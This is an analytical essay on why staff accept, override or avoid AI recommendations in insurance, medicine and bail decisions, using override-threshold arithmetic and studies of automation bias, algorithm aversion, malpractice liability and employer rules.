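# Incentives and friction in work done with AI: why staff follow, override, over-document or abandon AI tools

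## What an operator weighs before accepting, overriding or avoiding an AI recommendation

Hospitals, courts, insurers, banks and shops use AI systems to produce scores, diagnoses, prices or drafts that an employee then accepts or rejects. How well this works depends on the system's accuracy, the employee's skill, and how each choice affects the employee's own time, pay, standing and risk of blame. These personal consequences can lead a competent employee to accept a result she believes is wrong.

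An AI system at an insurance company might recommend refusing a water damage claim when the claims reviewer suspects that it has misread the plumber's report. She can accept the refusal with one click and move on to the next file. To pay the claim, she has to fill in a form giving her reasons, and her supervisor will ask her about it the next morning. She may well be right about the report, but still accept the refusal to avoid the form and the questions.

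The reviewer is the *operator*, the person who receives an AI system's output and decides what to do with it. The *recommendation* is the output she may accept or reject, and an *override* is a decision that departs from it. *Friction* is the time, steps, waiting and effort that a procedure adds to an action, as the form does. An *incentive* is anything that makes an outcome better or worse for the operator personally, including pay, blame and reputation. The supervisor's question is partly friction, because it takes ten minutes, and partly an incentive, because it may count against her. She could instead avoid the system, by not consulting it or by using it only in name, but that choice depends on a separate comparison between the effort of consulting a tool and the help she expects from it.

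The insurer has what economists call a *principal-agent problem*. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it, but cannot see how much effort the agent makes and does not bear the same burdens. Here, the insurer can see that the reviewer accepted the refusal, but not whether she read the plumber's report first.

Sometimes the operator and the firm want different things. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) gives the example of a loan manager whose bias against certain groups of applicants works against the firm's profits. He may therefore reject recommendations that the firm would want him to follow. The claims reviewer wants the right claims paid, as her employer does, but she bears the burden of an override.

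### The override threshold

Four quantities are enough to describe an operator's choice. Let q be her estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong, F her personal loss from following a wrong recommendation, O her personal loss from overriding a right one, and k the friction of overriding. F and O are averages over what may happen later. For example, if a wrong acceptance comes to light one time in four and she then loses 80, F is 20.

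Accepting costs her qF on average. Overriding costs (1 − q)O + k, because she has to fill in the form whether or not she turns out to be right. Overriding is therefore cheaper when

qF > (1 − q)O + k.

Collecting the terms in q gives q(F + O) > O + k, and so

q > (O + k) / (F + O).

The right-hand side is the *override threshold*: how probable an AI error must seem before overriding is the operator's cheaper choice.

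The figures in the table are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The reviewer's O is three times her F because she takes all the blame for a mistaken override but shares the blame for a mistaken acceptance with the system. The insurer loses the same amount from either error and is barely affected by the form.

| Whose costs | F | O | k | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | 20 | 60 | 8 | 0.85 |
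| The insurer | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0.51 |
| The reviewer, when wrong acceptances seldom surface | 5 | 60 | 8 | 1.05 |

Suppose the operator puts the chance of an AI error, q, at 0.7. On average, accepting costs her 14 and overriding costs her 26, so she accepts. The insurer would prefer an override, which costs it an average of 32, compared with 70 if she accepts. Their preferences conflict in this way whenever q is between 0.51 and 0.85. Abolishing the form would lower her threshold for overriding only from 0.85 to 0.75, closing less than a third of the gap. The rest of the gap comes from the difference between O and F.

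In the last row the threshold is above 1, so this reviewer never overrides, even when she is certain that the system has made a mistake, because she loses 5 by accepting the mistake and 8 by filling in the form. The threshold passes 1 exactly when k is greater than F. O does not affect that condition, since somebody who is certain has no fear of being wrong, so an employer's promise to forgive mistaken overrides will not change her decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) hold that a person can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has the control to carry it out. The reviewer in the last row has both but lacks a reason of her own to act. Gaube and colleagues also list motivation among the human factors that oversight depends on.

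F can be very low in real work because many wrong acceptances leave no trace. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives the example of a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant. If the judge jails him on an algorithm's advice, nobody finds out whether he would have behaved well on release, but if the judge releases him against the advice and he commits a crime, the mistake is public.

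McLaughlin and Spiess formalize this as a principal-agent model. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action (jail) and a risky one (release), using her own private information and the algorithm's recommendation. She bears the same losses as the principal, plus an extra loss whenever she goes against the recommendation and is wrong. They attribute that extra loss to audits, backlash and, for doctors, possible malpractice suits, since a doctor whose procedure has done harm must show that she followed accepted medical practice. In terms of F and O, her threshold is O/(F + O), which is the formula above with k set to zero and the extra loss included in O.

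They prove that a larger extra loss never makes her follow the recommendation less, and never leaves the principal better off. The extra loss leads her to disregard information that she has and the algorithm lacks. In some settings, the principal would do better to give her no recommendation at all. In their simplest example, if the extra loss for a mistaken release equals the sum of the two ordinary losses, the judge releases against a jailing recommendation half as often as she would without the extra loss. These theorems establish what follows if the extra loss exists, but not how large it is in any actual court or hospital.

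The reviewer's q depends on how much of the case she has read. If she hasn't opened the plumber's report, she knows only how often the system errs in general. If that is one time in twenty, her q is 0.05, and even the insurer would want her to accept. She has to read the report before her q can rise high enough to justify an override, and nobody sees the effort that takes.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a human agent who chooses how hard to work at finding out which project is best, alongside an AI that finds out with a fixed probability E. As E rises, the human works less and may "fall asleep at the wheel". Her effort drops most when the AI has the final decision, but it also drops when she has it, because she can fall back on the AI's choice. Take the simplest cost function in the paper and invented values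 under which the AI's preferred project is worth half as much to the human as her own. Raising E from 0.5 to 0.8 then cuts her effort from 0.75 to 0.6 when she decides and from 0.5 to 0.2 when the AI does. The paper concludes that an organisation may sometimes do better with a less reliable AI than it could obtain. No one in the model blames the agent for overriding the AI, so this problem is separate from that of the reviewer's form.

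### Costs, excessive trust and aversion

An operator can also accept a wrong recommendation because she believes it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too much and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of this bias from a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The suggested category was correct for the first 10, which built up the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to a deployed product. Excessive trust looks like a likelier explanation than self-interest, because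 it is hard to see what a radiologist in such a test gains personally by agreeing with a wrong category.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use that term for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, and they found it strongest after people had seen the algorithm err. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Those who had watched the model chose it less often. The result held in later studies with a different forecasting task, and with another person's forecasts as the alternative. Even people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster were less likely to choose it,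 although in one of the four comparisons that difference could be chance.

Avoiding the model lost the participants money, so it was aversion rather than a response to incentives. In the first study, betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves.

In later experiments, the effect disappears as the AI's reported error gets smaller or the human's gets larger, according to *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports no clear difference between the damage done by errors on easy tasks and errors on hard ones. Participants bid an average of $0.23 for the tool after it failed on an easy task and $0.25 after it failed on a hard one.

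Automation bias makes the operator's q too low, and algorithm aversion makes it too high. Incentives and friction change F, O and k but not q. An employer who sees only that the reviewer clicked "accept" cannot tell which of these influenced the decision.

Experiments can partly separate them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people obscure questions about films, chosen so that the AI's answers were nearly always wrong, and let them decline to answer. In the fourth of five experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Among people who could consult the AI, the incentive reduced average requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%, and raised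 the share of "I don't know" responses from 2% to 8%. Among people who had the same incentive but no AI, 41% of responses were "I don't know".

Costs mattered, but they explain only part of the reliance. Blame can't explain the rest, because no supervisor would question participants who ignored the advice. Belief is a more likely explanation. In the third experiment, access to the AI raised participants' average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake. However, ten cents is a small penalty compared with a reprimand, and larger stakes might have had more effect.

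*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when overriding an AI takes more effort. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. People who had to take the extra step made fewer corrections. They let more wrong figures through but also altered fewer right ones, and their accuracy did not suffer (68% with the step and 66% without, a difference that disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis). This is roughly what we would expect if the extra step raised the threshold for overriding, since it would discourage mistaken overrides as well as correct ones. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

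In the same experiment, people with a favourable view of AI let more wrong figures through than sceptics did. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about friction, because Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random and had measured them for fewer than half of the participants.

An operator who trusts the system too much needs better information about when it fails, although a few early failures may not be enough. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and it made no difference to how people handled the next seven, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. For operators who are averse to using an algorithm, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) proposes letting them adjust its forecasts, since being able to do so even slightly makes people more willing to use it. Neither remedy helps the reviewer whose F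 is 5. She already knows that the system is wrong, and she will act differently only if her incentives change.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that their extra loss could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. If the operator treats the recommended action as her starting point, the same mistake hurts more when she departs from the recommendation than when she follows it. O is then high even without an audit or a supervisor, and she will still be reluctant to override even if her employer removes every penalty.

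### What the formula leaves out

The most obvious omission is professional duty. Many reviewers would fill in the form at a q of 0.6 because a family is owed the money. The arithmetic still works if F includes a bad conscience, but an employer can then no longer determine F from its own rules. The formula also becomes hard to refute, because a strong enough conscience could explain any override. It is more useful to keep F, O and k for burdens that somebody could in principle observe, and to treat duty as a reason people sometimes do better than the formula predicts.

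The formula describes someone who stops to compare two drawbacks, but a reviewer with forty files to clear before lunch may act out of habit instead. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies of automated and decision support systems, links complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. An employer who reduces k for such a reviewer may see no change, because she doesn't weigh it.

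The reviewer is also uncertain about q itself. Her screen doesn't show the probability that this particular refusal is wrong, and her own estimate may be little better than a hunch. A hunch is enough for someone who cares only about average cost, because both sides of the comparison rise or fall in proportion to q. But she can also telephone the plumber, an option the formula omits. At a q of 0.5, the insurer would very much like her to call, since almost anything she learned could change the decision it wants. Her own threshold for overriding the refusal is 0.85, so unless the plumber is likely to settle the matter almost beyond doubt, she would spend ten minutes on the call and then refuse the claim anyway.

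## How fear of legal liability changes the decision

Unlike a claims reviewer, who answers to her supervisor, a doctor who overrides an AI system may have to answer to a court if the patient is harmed and sues. The prospect of a lawsuit can raise both F, the doctor's loss from following a wrong recommendation, and O, the doctor's loss from overriding a right one. Which rises more depends on how judges and juries treat a doctor who disagreed with the AI.

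### Why lawyers expected doctors to use AI only for confirmation

In malpractice law, a doctor is negligent if her treatment falls below the *standard of care*, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. A patient who sues must show that the treatment fell below this standard and caused the injury. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works out what this rule would mean for doctors who use AI. In its example, a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer consults an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. There are eight cases, depending on whether the AI recommends the standard dose, whether its advice is right for this patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

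| AI recommends | The advice is | The doctor | Dose given | Patient harmed? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | right | follows it | standard | no | no |
| Standard dose | right | rejects it | non-standard | yes | probably |
| Standard dose | wrong | follows it | standard | yes | no |
| Standard dose | wrong | rejects it | non-standard | no | no |
| Non-standard dose | right | follows it | non-standard | no | no |
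| Non-standard dose | right | rejects it | standard | yes | no |
| Non-standard dose | wrong | follows it | non-standard | yes | probably |
| Non-standard dose | wrong | rejects it | standard | no | no |

The doctor is exposed to liability in only two cases, and in both she gave the non-standard dose and the patient was harmed. Following the AI's advice does not protect her if she gives that dose. She is protected if she gives the standard dose, even if the AI rightly advised against it.

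*4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* (Ridley) quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that the safest way to use medical AI, in terms of liability, is "as a confirmatory tool". But an AI system can improve a treatment decision only when its advice differs from what the doctor would have done anyway, and in those cases she has a legal reason to ignore it.

Invented figures show how strong that reason could be. Suppose that either kind of mistake does 10 units of harm to the doctor's reputation, and that giving a harmful non-standard dose adds legal risk equal to another 40. When the AI recommends the standard dose, F is 10 and O is 50, so her override threshold (leaving friction aside) is 50/60, or 0.83. When it recommends the non-standard dose, F is 50 and O is 10, so the threshold is 0.17. In both cases she gives the standard dose unless she is at least 83% sure that the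 non-standard dose is better. The AI's advice may change how sure she is, but it does not reduce her legal risk.

In October 2025, Gerke still said that the safest way to use AI was for confirmation, according to Medical Economics (2025). Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a model in which worries about liability lead doctors to consult AI mainly when they expect it to confirm their judgment.

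In a passage that HealthExec quotes, Price and colleagues predict that the law will let doctors cite AI advice to defend a non-standard treatment well before courts hold anyone liable for rejecting such advice.

### How potential jurors judge the same cases

In the United States, lay juries commonly decide the malpractice cases that go to trial, so it matters how ordinary people judge a doctor who disagreed with an AI system. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the four cases in which the patient is harmed on about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. They analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks, and the results were similar with everyone included.

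*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. It included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a treatment met the standard of care.

Each participant read one randomly chosen version of the story. A patient called Ella has ovarian cancer, and her hospital routinely uses a system called Oncology-AI. The system recommends the standard or the non-standard dose, the doctor accepts or rejects that advice, and Ella gets worse and sues. Participants who were doctors had to imagine themselves as medical experts, and the others as jurors. The instructions stated that the treatment had caused the harm, so participants only had to judge the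 doctor's conduct. They rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

Both teams compared the ratings with four models. In the *Follow Standard Care* model, which corresponds to the grid above, ratings depend only on the dose. In the *Follow AI* model, they depend only on whether the doctor agreed with the AI. They depend on both factors in the *Follow Both* model and on neither in the *Discretionary* model, where people leave the choice to the doctor.

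| AI's advice and the doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, Tobia and colleagues | US adults, Tacconelli and colleagues | German adults, Tacconelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Non-standard, accepted | non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard, rejected | standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard, rejected | non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

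In the newer American sample, doctors were rated 0.42 points higher on average when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether that dose was standard (5.45 against 5.03) or non-standard (5.16 against 4.74). Giving the standard dose added 0.29 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejected standard advice therefore lost 0.42 points for contradicting the AI and 0.29 for giving the non-standard dose, so her rating was 0.71 lower than if she had accepted. A doctor who rejected non-standard advice also lost 0.42 points but gained 0.29 for giving the standard dose, so her rating was 0.13 lower than if she had accepted.

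This is the Follow Both pattern, which Tobia and colleagues had also found. They checked whether it came from two groups of participants, one favoring the AI's advice and the other favoring standard care. The ratings showed no sign of such a split, and 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint of the importance scale.

Tacconelli and colleagues report that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice were statistically equivalent, but this claim is weaker than it sounds because they tested only whether the difference was smaller than half a standard deviation. That is about 0.8 points here, more than the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated decisions. In the earlier study, the same test also found equivalence, even though people rated acceptance significantly higher, by 0.54 points. The confidence interval in the newer American sample is more informative.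 It runs from 0.10 points in favour of rejecting to 0.36 in favour of accepting, so if rejecting non-standard advice protects a doctor at all, the protection is slight.

The penalty for rejecting standard advice was 0.71 points in the replication, compared with 1.90 in the original study. Attitudes may have changed, but the two teams also recruited from different survey panels, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

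The German doctors were more lenient than either group of laypeople. On average, they gave 6.03 for accepting standard advice and 5.31 for rejecting it, and they rated accepting non-standard advice about as highly as accepting standard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues place them in the Follow Both model as well, but the evidence for this is weak. The model requires the dose to affect the ratings, and in this small sample its effect could easily have been chance (P = 0.23). Follow AI fits the doctors' ratings about as well. The German laypeople instead leaned towards standard care. The AI's support raised their rating of a doctor who gave the standard dose by 0.30 points, but raised it by only 0.07 for one who gave the non-standard dose.

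Price and colleagues were therefore half right about the incentive, at least the part that jurors create. When the AI recommends standard care, O is greater than F and the doctor has a reason to go along. When the AI recommends something else, F and O are about equal, her threshold returns to roughly 0.5, and liability gives her little reason to follow or override the AI. The American ratings also depart from the predicted order of change, because a matching AI recommendation already improves the rating of a doctor who departs from standard care, and a conflicting one already worsens the rating of a doctor who keeps to it, each by 0.42 points.

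### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

In May 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* about a radiologist sued by a patient or the patient's family over a missed diagnosis. The 1,334 participants read about either a brain bleed (652) or a cancer (682) and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. For each case, one group read nothing about AI. The other four read that an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, with or without a figure for how often the system is wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of each group that sided against the radiologist.

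| What participants heard | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of participants siding against her was 16.6 percentage points higher than with no AI in the bleed case and 13.5 points higher in the cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, the share fell from 56.3% without AI to 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. The chemotherapy experiments had no group without AI, so they could not make this comparison. Working with such a system seems to increase a radiologist's legal risk when she disagrees with it, without reducing that risk much when she agrees.

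In the case of the bleed, participants who knew that half of the AI's alarms are false were 24 percentage points less likely to side against a radiologist who had contradicted the AI. In the case of the cancer, the same information made a difference of less than 6 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of about 136 people.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to imagine AI as infallible and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explains the effect of the 50% figure well but the effect of the 1% figure less well, because a system that is wrong in one all-clear out of a hundred still sounds close to infallible. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed such a reliable system missed must have been hard to see. To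 separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a group who were told that the AI's all-clears were often wrong.

The chemotherapy and radiology experiments agree that a doctor is worst placed legally when she rejected advice that proved right and can't point to standard care in her defence. A radiologist who dismissed a correct alarm is in this position, whereas a doctor who gave Ella the standard dose against the AI's advice can at least say that most of her colleagues would have done the same. Tobia and colleagues point out that Ella always comes to harm, so any advice her doctor accepted was wrong and any advice her doctor rejected was right. Real lawsuits have the same bias. A patient whose doctor rightly overrode the AI has no injury to sue over, so juries never see the overrides that worked. When they do see an override, the AI's recommendation was correct and the doctor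 did something else, so they can easily conclude that the harm was avoidable.

McLaughlin and Spiess assumed an extra loss of this kind in their model of the judge and the algorithm. In radiology, this loss could be much larger for one mistake than for the other. If the radiologist follows a false alarm, the patient has another scan and probably no reason to sue. If she dismisses a true one, she may be sued and would probably lose. F is then close to zero and O is large, which puts her threshold for dismissing an alarm close to 1. If half of a system's alarms are false, a radiologist who never dismisses one will send as many healthy patients for further tests as patients who need them.

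### What clinicians say they are afraid of

*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2022 interviews with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors from one American health system. The interviews covered several hypothetical AI tools, including one that identifies patients at risk of suicide. One psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault, because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system. A family doctor worried about the opposite case, in which the tool flags a patient, the doctor talks to him and finds no immediate danger, and he then kills himself.

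The first fear is about F and the second about O, and the verdicts on the radiologist give some support to both. Half of the participants sided against the radiologist even when the AI had also missed the bleed, so agreeing with the AI is a poor defence. More sided against the radiologist when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI.

General practitioners in the UK are less certain. Kharko, Locher and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, surveyed 1,006 of them in February 2024 about chatbots such as ChatGPT. The largest group (44%) did not know how the tools would affect their risk of legal action, while 34% expected a higher risk, 20% expected no change and 2% expected a lower risk. One respondent feared that "a patient will sue me for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Like the radiologist with the alarms, he risks little by ordering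 a needless test but could lose a great deal by skipping one that mattered.

GPs who had used a chatbot in their clinical work were more likely than those who hadn't to expect no change in their legal risk (35% compared with 16%) and less likely to say they did not know (27% compared with 48%). Nearly the same share of both groups expected a higher risk (31% of users and 34% of non-users). The respondents were volunteers from a doctors' website, and those with strong views may have been keener to answer.

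Radiologists in Britain's NHS seem to have changed their minds more. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of a system that prioritises chest X-rays, found that liability was the main ethical and legal concern before the software was introduced. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with it at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it. They reasoned that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, whereas the software analysed only one X-ray.

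*Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a meta-analysis of surveys of staff who carry out bowel examinations, reports that the share who worried about accountability for an AI misdiagnosis ranged from 12% to 85% across four surveys. Familiarity with AI may also explain part of this variation. In the survey where 85% were worried, only 28% were familiar with AI. In another, with a similar share of senior staff, 19% were worried and 77% were familiar with it. Comparing two surveys can't establish the cause, and people who worry less about AI may be more willing to learn about it.

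A doctor who has stopped worrying about lawsuits will override an AI tool's advice more readily, even if her legal position hasn't changed. Her feeling comfortable doesn't indicate what a court would decide.

### From mock verdicts to real claims

The experiments measure how people judge a doctor after harm has occurred. A doctor choosing a treatment also has to consider how likely each option is to cause harm, and Tobia and colleagues stress that this can outweigh the incentive to accept standard advice. Suppose she is 90% sure the recommended dose is wrong, and either mistake would injure the patient. Following the advice is then nine times as likely to cause an injury as overriding it, so liability would favour following it only if a mistaken override cost her more than nine times as much as a mistaken acceptance. The mock verdicts show no sign of such a gap. Even when the AI had found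 the bleed, the share siding against the radiologist was less than a third higher than with no AI.

The ratings are also an imperfect guide to verdicts. In the newer American sample, the average participant rated all four decisions above the midpoint of the scale, meaning more reasonable than not. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the Americans they recruited because they did not finish the survey or failed attention checks. The rest gave their ratings alone after reading a short story about one cancer patient, whereas a real jury hears experts for each side and then deliberates. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports from a later experiment on radiologists' use of AI that the details of their routine can matter too. The German doctors came from four academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than court-appointed experts.

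Jurors' opinions may not matter when the legal rule is clear. If a judge dismisses the case against a doctor who kept to standard care, no jury can blame her for ignoring the AI. Most claims also settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues answer that lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind, so jurors' opinions have some influence even on cases they never hear. Both sides agree that the legal rule matters for patients' care. In their response to the experiment, *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) expect doctors to accept surprising recommendations more often if the law shields them, and to reject even correct ones if any departure from standard practice can make them liable.

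Real cases offer little guidance so far. Stanford HAI (2024) analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software. These included cases about doctors' use of software in care decisions, defects in software for managing care or resources, and faults in software inside medical devices. The brief adds that patients may struggle to win claims against software developers because ordinary product liability rules fit software badly. If so, patients may have a better chance of winning claims against doctors and hospitals.

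More claims are coming. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI systems. A claim is only an allegation, and it is unclear from these reports whether the doctors had followed the AI or overridden it.

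Experts still place responsibility for the final decision on the clinician. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a review from June 2026, adds that if AI tools become part of the standard of care, doctors may face liability for ignoring them. In Price and colleagues' grid, giving the standard dose would then no longer protect a doctor who had rejected the AI's correct advice to depart from it.

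No experiment here showed a doctor treating a patient differently because she feared a lawsuit. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors work out their legal risk case by case. They think malpractice law is more likely to affect treatment indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' risk management. A doctor may therefore follow a recommendation because her hospital requires her to justify every departure from it, without thinking about what a jury would say.

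## How employers' rules make overriding costly

A hospital that makes its doctors justify every departure from an AI recommendation makes overriding more burdensome, regardless of legal liability. Employers control much of this burden because they decide who has to fill in a form, get a signature, meet a target or face discipline. Even when managers have a good reason for each of these rules, staff may accept recommendations they believe are wrong.

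### Four rules and what they do to the threshold

Suppose an operator loses 20 from either kind of mistake and can override without friction. Her override threshold is 0.5, so she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. The table, again using invented figures, shows her threshold after her employer adds one rule.

| Rule | F | O | k | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
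| None | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| She must write down a reason for each override | 20 | 20 | 8 | 0.70 |
| A supervisor must approve each override | 20 | 10 | 15 | 0.83 |
| Each override counts against an adherence target | 20 | 20 | 12 | 0.80 |
| She faces discipline if an override proves wrong | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0.75 |

Having to write down a reason for overriding the AI adds friction even when the employee is right. She can accept its output without explaining herself, so the rule burdens only overriding. If she had to write a similar note whenever she accepted, the two burdens would cancel out and her threshold for overriding would return to 0.50.

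Requiring approval adds more friction, because she has to find the supervisor and argue her case. But a supervisor who has signed shares the blame if the override turns out badly, so O may fall. In this example, she would override more readily than with no rule if the friction of getting the signature were less than 5, and much less readily if it were 15. If the supervisor often refuses, she may ask for approval and still have to accept the AI's output.

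An *adherence target* is a required level of agreement with the AI's recommendations. It belongs in k rather than O because every override counts against the target, whether right or wrong. Discipline after a mistaken override raises O, so it cannot deter an operator who is certain that the AI is wrong. The form and the target can deter her because together they raise k to 20, the same as F, which brings her threshold to 1.

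### A reason for every override: bail in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee telephones a judge, who decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. The employee can give the judge a points-based risk score, calculated from a simple checklist about the defendant's criminal record, current charge and personal circumstances. In June 2011, a state law, HB463, added a recommendation that judges release defendants with low or moderate scores without demanding money. A judge who demanded it anyway had to give a reason.

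Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it, since the two usually come together. Judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, and the law did not change how the state calculated it. If recommendations only provide information, this one should have made little difference.

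Across about 131,000 cases, the law's recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. The rise occurred at every score from 0 to 13, the whole range the recommendation covered.

The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, so the comparison may partly reflect some judges hearing it for the first time. Albright tries to correct for this, estimating that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she concludes that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, even though a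 judge hardly needs a score to see that such people are low risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the legislature. This lowers F in the formula. Suppose a judge used to lose 40 when a released defendant offended and 10 when the judge demanded money needlessly. He would demand money whenever he put the risk above 0.20. If the law's protection reduces the 40 to 25, he demands it only above 0.29. Having to give a reason adds little, because a judge could satisfy the rule with a couple of words on the telephone, such as "flight risk". If k is 1, his threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.31.

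The data are consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should obey a new statute, regardless of their reputations. Albright also cites Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency stopped recommending release. But the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

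Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, analysed more than a million criminal cases and found that the law changed how Kentucky's judges set bail, but the change faded as they returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), releases without bail payments rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, and more than half of that gain had gone by the beginning of 2016. Albright's data stop in June 2013, so the two studies don't conflict. Kentucky also kept its scoring method fixed only until then, and later changes to it could explain part of the decline.

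Having to give a reason was unlikely to keep judges from overriding for long, since it took two seconds, especially once they had a stock phrase ready. They also had a lasting incentive to be strict, because Kentucky's trial judges win and keep their seats in elections (American Constitution Society, 2018), and a mistaken release is still the error that voters hear about.

A rule can change operators' decisions without achieving much of its purpose. Stevenson found that even while judges followed the law, the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial increased.

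### Blame for the override that went wrong

Following a recommendation can protect an official from blame, while departing from it can expose him to criticism. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment. Without the assessment, the bail decision would still have looked bad, but his critics would have had one less document to use against him.

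This is a single anecdote about an elected official, and no employer disciplined him. But the incentive would be much the same for an employee whose manager reviews only the overrides that ended badly. Albright also quotes a school therapist on how hard it is to let a student go home after an algorithm has rated them high risk. Even without a written rule, expecting someone to check the rating afterwards is enough to cause the therapist's fear.

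An employer could reduce the gap by treating wrong overrides and wrong acceptances alike. In the table, discipline for a wrong override raised O from 20 to 60 and the threshold to 0.75. If a wrong acceptance brought the same discipline, F would also be 60 and the threshold would return to 0.50. The employer would have to find the wrong acceptances, however, and these rarely lead to a complaint or an incident report.

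### Staying within 1% of nH Predict

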